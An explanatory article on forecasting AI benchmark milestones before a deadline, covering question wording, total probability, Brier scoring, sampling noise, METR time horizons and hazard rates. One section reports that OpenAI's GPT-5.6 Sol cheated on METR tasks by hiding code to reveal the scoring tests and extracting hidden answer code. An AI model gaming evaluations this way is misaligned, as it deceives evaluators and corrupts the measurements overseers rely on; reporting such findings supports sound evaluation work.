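# Forecasting AI capability milestones that may be reached or revised before a deadline

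## What a question with a deadline asks

AI developers and outside researchers measure AI capabilities largely with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a score is usually the percentage of tasks a system gets right. The score depends on both the model and its harness, which is the software and settings used to run the model on the tasks, so one model can have different scores on the same benchmark.

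Many forecasts about AI answer a question about such a score, for example whether any system will reach 80% by the end of the year, or whether a given company will still hold first place in the table on a given day. On websites such as Metaculus, forecasters answer with a probability, and in prediction markets they trade on the outcome. A good answer depends on the current score or ranking, how likely it is to change before the deadline, and whether anyone will change the benchmark or the terms of the question in the meantime. The current score or ranking is the easiest of these to look up, so it is tempting to consider only that.

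### The parts of a question

A forecasting question about CodeTest, an invented benchmark of 200 programming tasks, might be "Will any AI system score at least 80% on CodeTest by 31 December?" The event is a system reaching the required score, the threshold is 80%, and the deadline is 31 December. The resolution criteria are the written rules for settling the question. They specify a resolution source, the page, dataset or body whose figures are used, which here might be the leaderboard that CodeTest's maintainers publish. Once the event has happened or the deadline has passed, someone applies the criteria and the question "resolves" Yes or No.

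Researchers who test AI forecasters build their questions from similar parts. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), each question has a title, a body with detailed resolution criteria, and a resolution date. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed list of mutually exclusive outcomes and repeats each question at successive dates because the evidence changes.

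Most of the advice in Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* concerns the resolution criteria. Question writers should define their terms, choose an authoritative source, and name a fallback if it stops publishing. They should also check that a clairvoyant, handed the question, could say definitively whether the criteria came true, a test the guidelines credit to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. "Will AI master CodeTest?" fails because a clairvoyant would have to ask what "master" means. Metaculus also stores a resolution date with every question, but the guidelines describe it as often a guess and not binding, so the deadline that counts is the one in the question's text.

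Even a carefully worded question may have to be annulled, which means closing it without a Yes or No because its criteria can no longer be applied. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). The researchers also had an expert check 100 of their machine-written questions, and the expert annulled three. In all three the resolution source lacked the data, once because a US government shutdown had stopped the collection.

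### By-date and snapshot questions

A by-date question resolves Yes if the event happens at any time up to the deadline, while a snapshot question resolves on how things stand at one stated moment. The Metaculus guidelines give sample wordings for both kinds, one asking whether X will happen before 1 January 2040 and the other asking for the value of X on that day according to a named source. In casual conversation people rarely say which kind they mean, even though the difference can reverse the answer.

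Suppose two questions about CodeTest are open. The by-date question is whether any system will score at least 80% by 31 December. The snapshot question is whether the top score on the leaderboard on 31 December will be at least 80%. In October a new model scores 82%. In November the maintainers correct errors in the answer keys and rescore every system, which lowers the new model's score to 78%. No system scores higher before the year ends. If the criteria accept scores as first published, the by-date question resolves Yes in October, and the snapshot question resolves No.

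There is a fixed relation between the two. If the score stands at 80% or more on the last day, then it reached 80% at some time up to the last day, so the by-date question can never be the less likely of the pair. (Paleka and colleagues use this rule as one of their checks on forecasters: if one event implies another, it must not receive the higher probability.) For the same threshold and deadline,

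P(snapshot Yes) = P(reached by the deadline) × P(still there at the deadline, if reached).

With a 50% chance of reaching the threshold and a 90% chance that the result then stands, the snapshot question deserves 45%.

The probability of reaching a milestone at any time before the deadline can exceed the probability of holding it on the last day only if the measure can go backwards. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) gives two examples of measures that cannot: the number of people who have climbed Everest never falls, and the men's 100-metre record time never rises. The best score ever recorded on a benchmark also never gets worse, unless somebody corrects the tasks or withdraws a result. But a laboratory can gain first place in a table and lose it within a month. A laboratory that leads today has therefore already met the condition of leading at some time before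 the deadline, though it may not lead on the last day.

### The static estimate and the basic identity

The static estimate is the probability that a question would resolve Yes if nothing relevant changed between now and the deadline. It is near zero for a by-date question about a milestone that no system has reached, and near 100% for a snapshot question about a lead that a laboratory already holds. It is seldom exactly 0% or 100%, because the published table may not quite match the quantity used to resolve the question.

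Forecasters are often told to start from the status quo. A prompt printed in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), adapted from a Metaculus template, has a language model write down the time left, the outcome if nothing changed, and one scenario for each answer. It adds that good forecasters give the status quo extra weight because the world mostly changes slowly. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) contains nearly the same instructions. Data from Bosse and colleagues give the advice some support. About 30% of Metaculus's Yes/No questions resolve Yes, and 29% of their own 1,499 did, though both figures combine questions where the status quo was No with questions where it was Yes. They also noticed that questions about whether a big institution would carry out an announced intention within three months almost always resolved No.

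In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere notes that predicting no change works well only until a change happens. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance each year, one happens every 50 years on average, and until it does, the people who said roughly 0% have a better record than the people who said 2%. A run of correct predictions of no change is therefore weak evidence that change is impossible, and it may be no evidence at all in a field where new models arrive often.

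So the static estimate needs a correction for change, and an identity from elementary probability supplies it:

P(Yes) = P(no change) × P(Yes if no change) + P(change) × P(Yes if change).

Imagine a laboratory that leads a benchmark table today, and a snapshot question on whether it will lead at the deadline. Treat a rival's release of a new model as the only change that matters. The forecaster puts the chance of such a release before the deadline at 40%. Without one, the laboratory has a 95% chance of still leading; with one, 30%. Then

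P(Yes) = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.57 + 0.12 = 0.69.

The 26-point difference between the static estimate of 95% and the forecast of 69% comes entirely from a possible rival release, which today's table does not show. The difference equals the chance of change multiplied by how much that change would lower the probability, here 0.4 × (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.26. Raising the chance of a release by ten points lowers the forecast by 6.5 points, while lowering the static estimate by five points lowers it by only three. In this example, an hour spent on the rival's release plans would probably improve the forecast more than an hour spent on the decimals in the table.

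This identity is the law of total probability. Because it is a theorem, a forecaster can go wrong only by using bad inputs or by stating an overall probability that doesn't match them. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven current language models for the second mistake, asking in separate calls for the overall probability and for the pieces. For the two most consistent models, the direct answer differed from the sum of the pieces by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors. Part of that link is mechanical, as Potash notes, since two different answers to the same question cannot both be right. The test items were also constructed records, such as inspection logs, with no deadlines in them. Still, the result suggests a simple check, in which a forecaster writes down a direct answer, works out the pieces separately, and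 distrusts both if they disagree.

Splitting a question may improve the final forecast, but this is less certain. On 500 questions, Bosse and colleagues had an AI system research and forecast three to five subquestions before it answered the main one. The average error score fell from 0.141 to 0.132, though the confidence intervals overlap. The subquestion research was also done two days after the main research, so some of the gain may have come from more searching and fresher news.

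### Three kinds of change

"Change" can mean three things, and a forecaster needs different evidence for each. The AI systems may change, as when a company releases a stronger model or withdraws one. The measurement may change while the systems stay the same, as when CodeTest's maintainers corrected their answer keys. Such a change to tasks, scoring or published results is a revision. The definition of the milestone may also change, either in the question itself or in the category it refers to.

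A benchmark score is easier to define than the broader phrases people care about. Sempere reports that a colleague knows of at least five ways to make "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence) precise enough to forecast. His own group defined a "leading lab" as one that had, within the past two years, carried out a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest ever at the time. Checking this requires good records of the largest runs, and Sempere doubts that these will always be available. Metaculus strongly discourages edits to a question once it has opened, and prediction markets have their own rules for such edits.

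The identity extends to several kinds of change if the branches do not overlap and together cover every possibility. The earlier example could also include a 10% chance of a revision, independent of the rival's release. A revision alone would leave the laboratory a 70% chance of leading. After a release, its chance would still be 30%, with or without a revision.

| What happens before the deadline | Chance | P(Yes) in that case | Contribution |
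|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.513 |
| Release only | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.108 |
| Revision only | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.042 |
| Both | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.012 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.675 |

The forecast falls from 69% to 67.5%. A revision matters little here because it is unlikely and would be only moderately harmful. If the lead were narrow and the benchmark were known to contain errors, a revision could matter more than the release.

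### Double counting

The easiest mistake to make with the identity is to use a static estimate that already includes change. Suppose a forecaster finds that the leader of the table kept first place in 70% of past periods of the same length. That is a useful base rate (the frequency of an outcome in comparable past cases), but rivals released models during those periods too, so the 70% already includes their effect. If the forecaster treats 70% as the static estimate and corrects it for a possible release, the result is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.54. This counts the risk of a release twice and lowers the forecast by 16 percentage points.

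It is easy to make the same error when extrapolating a trend. If the best score on CodeTest has risen by one point a month, a straight line adds three points over the next three months. Adding two more because "a new model is due in November" counts the effect of new models twice, since earlier models produced the trend.

*Judgmental Adjustments of Previously Adjusted Forecasts* (Önkal, Gönül and Lawrence, 2008) describes how this happens in companies, where a sales forecast passes through several departments and more than one may adjust it for the same reason. The paper does not test for this problem or measure how common it is. It also recounts an experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which students received a good statistical forecast and were paid for accuracy. The students changed a large share of the forecasts, earned less than if they had left them alone, and kept making changes even though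 the screen showed them the loss. OTexts' forecasting textbook, in *Judgmental adjustments*, advises leaving patterns in the data to the statistical model and adjusting only for significant additional information.

For a deadline question, this means choosing one starting point. A forecaster who starts from a static estimate adds every relevant change. One who starts from a base rate or a trend adds only what makes this period different from past ones. If rivals released models in 40% of past periods and one has now announced a date, making a release look 80% likely, the announcement is new information. The forecaster should then use the identity to lower the forecast once, from about 70% to about 43% (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.43).

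### What a probability claims, and how the Brier score grades it

Even with a forecast of 69%, the laboratory could easily lose its lead. A forecaster who gives 69% to many questions expects about 69 in 100 of them to resolve Yes. Metaculus accepts forecasts from 0.1% to 99.9%, so forecasters can't enter 0% or 100%.

The usual way to grade such claims comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to write down anything except what they believed. In the form that the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* recommends for Yes/No questions, the Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities f and the outcomes o, with Yes coded as 1 and No as 0:

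Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)².

A lower score is better, and zero is perfect. Brier's original version adds the errors on "rain" and "no rain" together, so its scores are exactly twice as large, which matters when comparing published figures.

If the true chance of Yes is p, the expected score on one question works out at (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term is beyond the forecaster's control, and the first is smallest when f equals p, so honesty is the best policy. Applied to the laboratory, with a true chance of 69%:

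| Forecast | Score if Yes | Score if No | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% (with change included) | 0.096 | 0.476 | 0.214 |
| 95% (static estimate) | 0.003 | 0.903 | 0.282 |
| 50% (no opinion) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The static estimate of 95% has a worse expected score than a 50% forecast. But the laboratory will probably keep its lead, in which case the static estimate will score better on this question than the 69% forecast. Bosse and colleagues point out that each question yields only one outcome, so it takes many questions to tell a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one. As a rough calculation, if the true chance is always 70%, the expected gap between those two forecasters' scores is 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. It takes about 340 independent questions for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error.

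## Estimating where the measure stands today

The 95% static estimate for the laboratory's lead was an assumption. For a real question, a forecaster has to estimate it from a published reading, which may be noisy, months old, or a measure of something slightly different from the quantity that settles the question. The gap between the reading and that quantity is the measurement error.

### Assuming no change, or continuing the line

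*Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, a set of lecture notes by the statistician Jacob Steinhardt, describes two simple starting points. A zeroth-order approximation assumes that tomorrow will look like today, or like the average of the last few similar cases. If the last three homework assignments took between 12 and 16 hours each, the next one probably will too, even if the student plans for seven. A first-order approximation extends a line through the recent values.

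Assuming no change works well for quantities that move slowly. The United States deported 332,227 people in 2016 and 337,287 in 2018, despite a change of president in between. The assumption works less well for border arrests, which have risen and fallen quickly. In February 2020, most people implicitly expected the end of March to look like the middle of February, and they were badly wrong. They could have seen the change coming by extending the trend in COVID-19 cases, but not by extending the trend in free intensive-care beds, which had hardly moved yet.

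Extrapolated trend lines fail when growth runs into a limit. COVID-19 cases were doubling about every 4.5 days in early 2020, and at that rate everyone in the world would have caught the disease within four months. For a quantity with an obvious ceiling, such as accuracy on a test, Steinhardt suggests a curve that starts out exponential and then flattens. He also thinks most people underestimate how long trends last.

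The static estimate treats the measure as constant, but a linear trend is useful for bringing an old reading up to date. Suppose the best score on CodeTest was 76% four months ago and had been rising by a point a month. The best system today could probably score about 80%, even if nobody has tested it. But if the question resolves on the leaderboard, the current value is 76% until someone submits a new result. Forecasters who update the reading must project any further growth from today, or they will count the last four months of progress twice.

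### Sampling error and run-to-run variation

The tasks in a benchmark are a sample of the tasks its designers could have written. Suppose a system would solve a share p of all such tasks. On a random sample of n tasks, its score has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is roughly how far the score typically lands from p. For a score of 80%,

500 tasks: √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points;

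43 tasks: √(0.8 × 0.2 / 43) = 0.061, or 6.1 percentage points.

Two standard errors either way cover about 95% of cases, so a score of 80% on 43 tasks is compatible with an ability of about 68% to 92%. On 500 tasks, the range is about 76% to 84%.

This error matters when estimating how good the system is at programming in general. It has little effect on a forecast of the CodeTest score, because every future run will use the same 200 tasks. If the designers happened to write easy tasks, those tasks will be just as easy in December. The remaining error comes from variation between runs. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

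The size of this remaining error depends on how many tasks are borderline for the model. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks are coin flips, the average score is 50% and the variance for a single task, 0.5 × 0.5, splits into two parts:

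0.25 = 0.167 (differences between tasks) + 0.083 (luck within tasks).

With 100 such tasks and one run of each, the total standard error is 5.0 points, but chance variation between runs of the same task would account for only 2.9 points on its own. METR runs each task six times, which would cut the 2.9 to 1.2. More runs would not reduce the 4.1 points that come from the choice of tasks. The split is approximate, since a model that solves a task nine times in ten still has a 53% chance of succeeding in all six runs.

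For a score of 80%, suppose the model always solves 70% of the tasks, never solves 10%, and has an even chance on the other 20%. One run of each task then gives these standard errors:

| Number of tasks | For ability on similar tasks | For a rerun of the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 6.1 points | 3.4 points |
| 200 | 2.8 points | 1.6 points |
| 500 | 1.8 points | 1.0 point |

Even the smaller error matters only if someone runs the system again. If the CodeTest leaderboard shows 78% and nobody reruns the system, 78% is the figure that counts, even if chance raised or lowered it. If the maintainers plan a rerun, chance affects both scores, and the difference between them has a standard error of √2 × 1.58 = 2.2 points. A system that first scored 78% then has about a 19% chance of reaching 80% on the rerun.

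### Why the best score tends to be too high

Most milestone questions are about the best score, and the best of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. If ten systems would each average 78% on CodeTest over many runs, with a run-to-run standard error of 1.6 points, the highest of their ten scores will be, on average, about one and a half standard errors above 78%. The top score on the leaderboard will therefore probably be just over 80%. The chance that at least one system reaches 80% is about two in three, although none would average 80% over many runs. The same thing happens when a company runs one model ten times and publishes the best result.

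For a by-date question that accepts any published score, this luck counts towards Yes. The forecaster should expect the record to run ahead of what the systems can reliably do. If the criteria require an independent rerun, the forecaster should expect the score to fall back. The size of the fall depends on how much the systems really differ:

expected rerun = average + w × (best score − average),

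where w is the variance of the systems' true scores divided by that variance plus the variance of the noise. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and the noise 1.6, w is 4/(4 + 2.56) = 0.61. A top score of 83% in a field that averages 78% would then fall to about 81% on a rerun.

METR found noise of this kind in an open competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. It had six AI models try to speed up an entry that volunteers had already tuned heavily. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, careful checking showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. When real gains are this small, an agent that keeps the fastest of many attempts can easily mistake noise for an improvement.

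### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure is harder to read than a percentage score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time. METR hires professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results. In a simple form the curve is

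P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half. With a horizon of 16 hours and β = 1, the model has an 80% chance on a four-hour task and a 20% chance on a 64-hour task. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, and the model itself usually finishes them several times faster than a human.

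The paper gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes. By February 2026, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from roughly 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so there was little to set an upper limit on the estimate. Lee also quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

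Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, adds two reasons in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). There are far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and the human times for the long ones are more often guesses. On the curve above with β = 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed on 43% of 16-hour tasks, and a model with a 24-hour horizon would succeed on 60%. With only ten tasks of that length, the standard error of each success rate would be about 16 points, almost as large as the 17-point gap. There is some evidence that the intervals are reasonable for earlier models. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, the new values generally fell within the old intervals.

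In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the 16-hour threshold

A confidence interval accounts for random error but not for disagreement about what counts as a success. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score the task. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

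METR's standard method counts such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The choice of scoring rule matters more than the random error that the standard interval describes, since the highest point estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, while the top of that interval is only eight times the bottom.

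Suppose we want the probability that a model's true horizon is at least 16 hours. For a rough static estimate, we can treat the point estimate as the median and assume that the logarithm of the horizon is normally distributed, taking the spread from the side of the interval that contains 16 hours. For the standard reading of GPT-5.6 Sol, the spread is ln(40/11.3)/1.96 = 0.645. The threshold is then ln(16/11.3)/0.645 = 0.54 standard deviations above the median, which leaves a 29% chance that the true horizon is higher.

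| Reading | Point estimate | 95% interval | Chance of at least 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 37% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 50% to 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating fails | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating succeeds | over 270 hours | none given | near 100% |

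Mythos Preview has a range because its point estimate is open-ended. The probability is 50% if the median is exactly 16 hours, and 74% if the median is 21.6 hours, the midpoint of the interval on a logarithmic scale.

A forecaster unsure which treatment of GPT-5.6 Sol is right can take a weighted average across all three. Weights of 70%, 20% and 10%, in the table's order, give 0.7 × 0.29 + 0.2 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 1.00, or about 50%. METR had good reason to doubt the largest figure, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

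These percentages are about ability. If the question instead resolves on METR's published point estimate, the static estimate under the standard method is close to zero, because 11.3 hours is below 16. METR publishes a horizon on its chart only when it considers the estimate reliable, and in early September 2026 the chart still had no entry for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Mythos Preview, the answer depends on whether the criteria accept "at least 16 hours" as a result.

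### Results that nobody has published

Random errors can push a score up or down, but the best published result can also lag behind what AI systems can already do. One reason is weak elicitation, meaning that the testers haven't drawn out the model's best performance. METR first tries a new model on a small set of tasks, chooses a harness for it and fixes spurious failures. After the main runs, it checks whether the model had a large enough token budget. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticized METR for not testing models in Claude Code or Codex, the coding tools made by Anthropic and OpenAI, and argued that much of the practical progress during 2025 came from such tools. METR now lists both among the harnesses it can choose.

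A METR evaluation also usually takes at least one or two weeks, and METR skips some models. In early September, its list of recent models without a horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. Even a published horizon may be for an older version of a model. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that METR tested a version of Mythos Preview from before its April launch. The analysis used the launch version's score on Anthropic's own capability index to predict a horizon of 40.3 hours, well beyond what METR's tasks could measure at the time.

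The best models may not be public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that all three are better than any model the public has seen. Outsiders can check little of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

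If a question is about the best AI system in existence, unreleased models should raise the static estimate. If it counts only public models, unreleased ones make a strong release before the deadline more likely, so the forecaster should include them in the chance of change. Including them in both places would count them twice.

### The reading in late 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take humans far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks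 that take a human about a work week.

This figure is second-hand and has no interval, but it is far enough above 16 hours for a rough estimate. Assuming a 40-hour work week, the chance that the true horizon is at least 16 hours is about 99% if the lower side of the interval is proportionally as wide as it was for Opus 4.6, and about 85% if it is as wide as in the 71-hour reading of GPT-5.6 Sol.

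Two rough checks give similar results. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a horizon of about five hours, and doubling that every four months for a year gives 40 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that Benjamin Todd, of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's capability index to estimate a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models. Both checks rely on METR's earlier measurements, so they are only partly independent of its reading.

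Naam argues that benchmark horizons are a poor guide to real work. By his calculation, models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's chart was four hours. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and that its human testers take longer because they lack the context employees have. Naam's figures hardly affect a question that resolves on METR's number, but they would greatly lower the static estimate for a question about whether AI can reliably do 16 hours of a researcher's actual work.

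## The chance that something happens before the deadline

If the milestone is 80% on CodeTest and the best score so far is 76%, the static estimate for the by-date question is close to zero. Almost all of the forecast therefore depends on what might happen before the deadline. To estimate that, a forecaster needs the rate at which such events happen and a way to convert it into a probability for a window of a given length.

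### From a rate to a probability

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose the hazard of some system reaching 80% on CodeTest is a constant 0.1 a month. The chance that this happens within six months is less than 60%, because multiplying the hazard by six counts the full monthly chance even for months in which the event may already have happened. The same method would give an impossible 120% for a year.

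Multiplying the chances that the event does not happen avoids this. Cut a window of length T into n short slices. The event fails to happen in any one slice with a probability of about 1 − hT/n, so it fails to happen in all of them with probability (1 − hT/n)^n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−hT), and therefore

P(event by time T) = 1 − exp(−hT).

For CodeTest, that gives 1 − exp(−0.6) = 45% over six months and 70% over a year. If the hazard varies, the total hazard over the window replaces hT. Solving for the hazard gives h = −ln(1 − P)/T, which lets a forecaster compare forecasts with different deadlines.

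### What a quiet month should do to a forecast

In the middle of 2022, Metaculus forecasters gave a chance of about 20% that Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelenskyy would meet for peace talks before 2023. Suppose three months then pass with no relevant news. The forecast should still fall, because half of the time in which they could meet has gone. Let p(s) be the chance, judged at time s, that the event will not happen by the deadline τ. With a constant hazard, the chance judged at a later time t, if the event still hasn't happened, is

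p(t) = p(s)^((τ − t)/(τ − s)).

The exponent is the share of the window that remains. If three of the six months pass without a meeting, the chance of no meeting in the other three is 0.8^(1/2) = 0.894, so the chance of a meeting has fallen from 20% to 10.6%. With one month left, it is under 4%.

The forecast will probably be lower in September, but that is no reason to lower it in June, because it might instead jump to 100%. In June there is a 10.6% chance that the two men meet within three months and an 89.4% chance that they don't, in which case the forecast drops to 10.6%. The average of the two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.106 × 1 + 0.894 × 0.106 = 0.20, which is the June forecast.

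A snapshot question cannot resolve Yes early, so its forecast usually should not fall just because time passes. Nobody can win an election before election day, so a quiet month does not lower a candidate's chance of winning. If the question is whether a current leader will still lead at the deadline, a quiet month should raise the forecast. The laboratory with a 69% chance of keeping its lead faced a 40% chance of a rival release. If half the window passes without one, the chance of a release in the other half is 1 − 0.6^(1/2) = 22.5%, and the forecast rises to 0.775 × 0.95 + 0.225 × 0.30 = 80%. But if a snapshot question is about a score that no system has reached yet, a system still has to reach it in the time that remains, so the forecast should fall much as a by-date forecast does.

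### Rising, falling and event-driven hazards

The hazard isn't always constant. In *Decay Functions*, Jonathan Mann, who is building an AI forecasting bot, describes four patterns. The hazard of a major earthquake in Seattle is roughly constant. The hazard of a deal in a debt-ceiling negotiation rises, because both sides gain by holding out. In Mann's illustration, 10% of the probability falls in the first eleven months and 55% falls on the last day before default. The hazard of a ceasefire collapsing is highest in the first days and then falls. In the fourth pattern, the hazard depends on a particular event. For example, a scheduled military exercise could turn into an attack, and most of that risk is gone once the exercise ends.

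A Weibull hazard covers the rising and falling cases with one extra number, k. It raises each time in the earlier formula to the power k:

p(t) = p(s)^((τ^k − t^k)/(τ^k − s^k)).

The hazard rises over time if k is above 1, falls if k is below 1, and stays constant if k equals 1. The table shows how a by-date forecast that starts the year at 50% changes as time passes without the event happening, with time counted from 1 January.

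| Time gone | Falling hazard (k = 1/3) | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Rising hazard (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 6 months | 13% | 29% | 45% |
| 9 months | 6% | 16% | 33% |
| 11 months | 2% | 6% | 15% |

To choose k, a forecaster can ask what probability they would give in July if the event hadn't happened by then. If they would say 50% now and 45% in July, k is about 3. The hazard often rises for a benchmark threshold such as 80%, because the best score usually has to pass through the high seventies first.

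For constant hazards, Mann uses a simpler rule that keeps the probability proportional to the time left. This approximates the exponential formula well only when the probability is small. Halfway through the window, the rule cuts a 20% forecast to 10%, compared with 10.6% under the exponential formula, and an 80% forecast to 40%, compared with 55%.

The linear rule leaves out a step. When the event hasn't happened, the forecaster can rule out every case in which it would have happened by now, and the remaining cases have to add up to 100% again. If P was the original forecast and a share F of that probability lay in the time that has gone, then

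updated forecast = P(1 − F)/(1 − PF).

Mann starts a debt-ceiling question at 70% and thinks it should still be close to 70% in November. With F = 0.1, the formula gives 68%. He also suggests that a 40% chance of a ceasefire collapsing within a year might be 10% or lower after six peaceful months. That is right if at least five-sixths of the risk lay in the first half of the year. (Even a constant hazard puts more than half of the probability in the first half of the window. For an 80% forecast, F is 0.69 at the midpoint.)

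Mann's bot treats a hazard as constant unless the question clearly suggests otherwise. Mann left out the event-driven pattern because he thought an AI model would too easily overreact to individual events.

### Why AI milestones depend on releases

For AI milestones, the event-driven pattern matters most, because a benchmark record changes only when somebody tests a new model or a better harness. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI lists four models that set records on the index between September 2024 and April 2025: o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Their releases were 96, 104 and 16 days apart, and the record rose by 6.0, 2.0 and 2.4 points.

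For a question like this, a list of expected releases is more useful than a monthly hazard. If release i has a chance r of arriving in time and a chance q of reaching the threshold if it does, then

P(reached by the deadline) = 1 − the product of (1 − r × q) over all releases.

Suppose one company is 80% likely to release a model before the CodeTest deadline, and the model would have a 40% chance of scoring at least 80%. A second company is 50% likely to release one, with a 50% chance of reaching that score. If the two are independent, the forecast is 1 − (1 − 0.32) × (1 − 0.25) = 49%. Two weeks without news before either release is due should barely change it. If the first company's model then scores 77%, or the company postpones the release until after the deadline, the forecast should drop to about 25% in a day. A forecaster who assumed a constant hazard would have lowered the forecast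 a little every week and then reacted too weakly to the score or the postponement.

A score counts only if it is published by the deadline. Because testing takes time, a model released in the last few days before the deadline may not count.

### How often the leader changes

A rate becomes useful again when many companies release models on dates that outsiders don't know. On 29 February 2024, Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's 352-day lead on Epoch's index. By Epoch's count, it was the first of 17 models to lead the index between then and June 2026. None led for as long as 100 days, and the median lead was about seven weeks.

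Suppose the question is whether a new model will take the lead within a month. One method uses the average rate of lead changes. There were 17 new leaders in 28 months, or 0.61 a month, which gives a chance of 1 − exp(−0.61) = 46%. The other method uses the median length of a lead. If that is seven weeks and the hazard is constant, the chance that a lead ends within a month (4.35 weeks) is 1 − 0.5^(4.35/7) = 35%.

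The two methods differ because the second assumes a constant hazard when it converts the median to a rate. Under a constant hazard, a few very long leads pull up the average, so the median is only 69% of the mean. The mean lead was about 50 days, so the median should have been about 35 days. It was about 49, so the leads were more regular than a constant hazard would make them.

One explanation is that the hazard is low just after a new leader arrives and rises as rivals finish their next models. If so, the chance that the leader is overtaken in the coming month should be lower after one week in the lead than after two months. The evidence for this is thin, because even with a constant hazard and a mean lead of 50 days, there is about an 8% chance that none of 17 leads would last 100 days.

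Small differences in counting matter less. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus took it. Epoch's count of 17 includes Claude 3 Opus taking the lead, so only 16 changes followed. With 16 changes, the first method gives 44%. Epoch also counts any increase as a new lead, even one within the margin of error.

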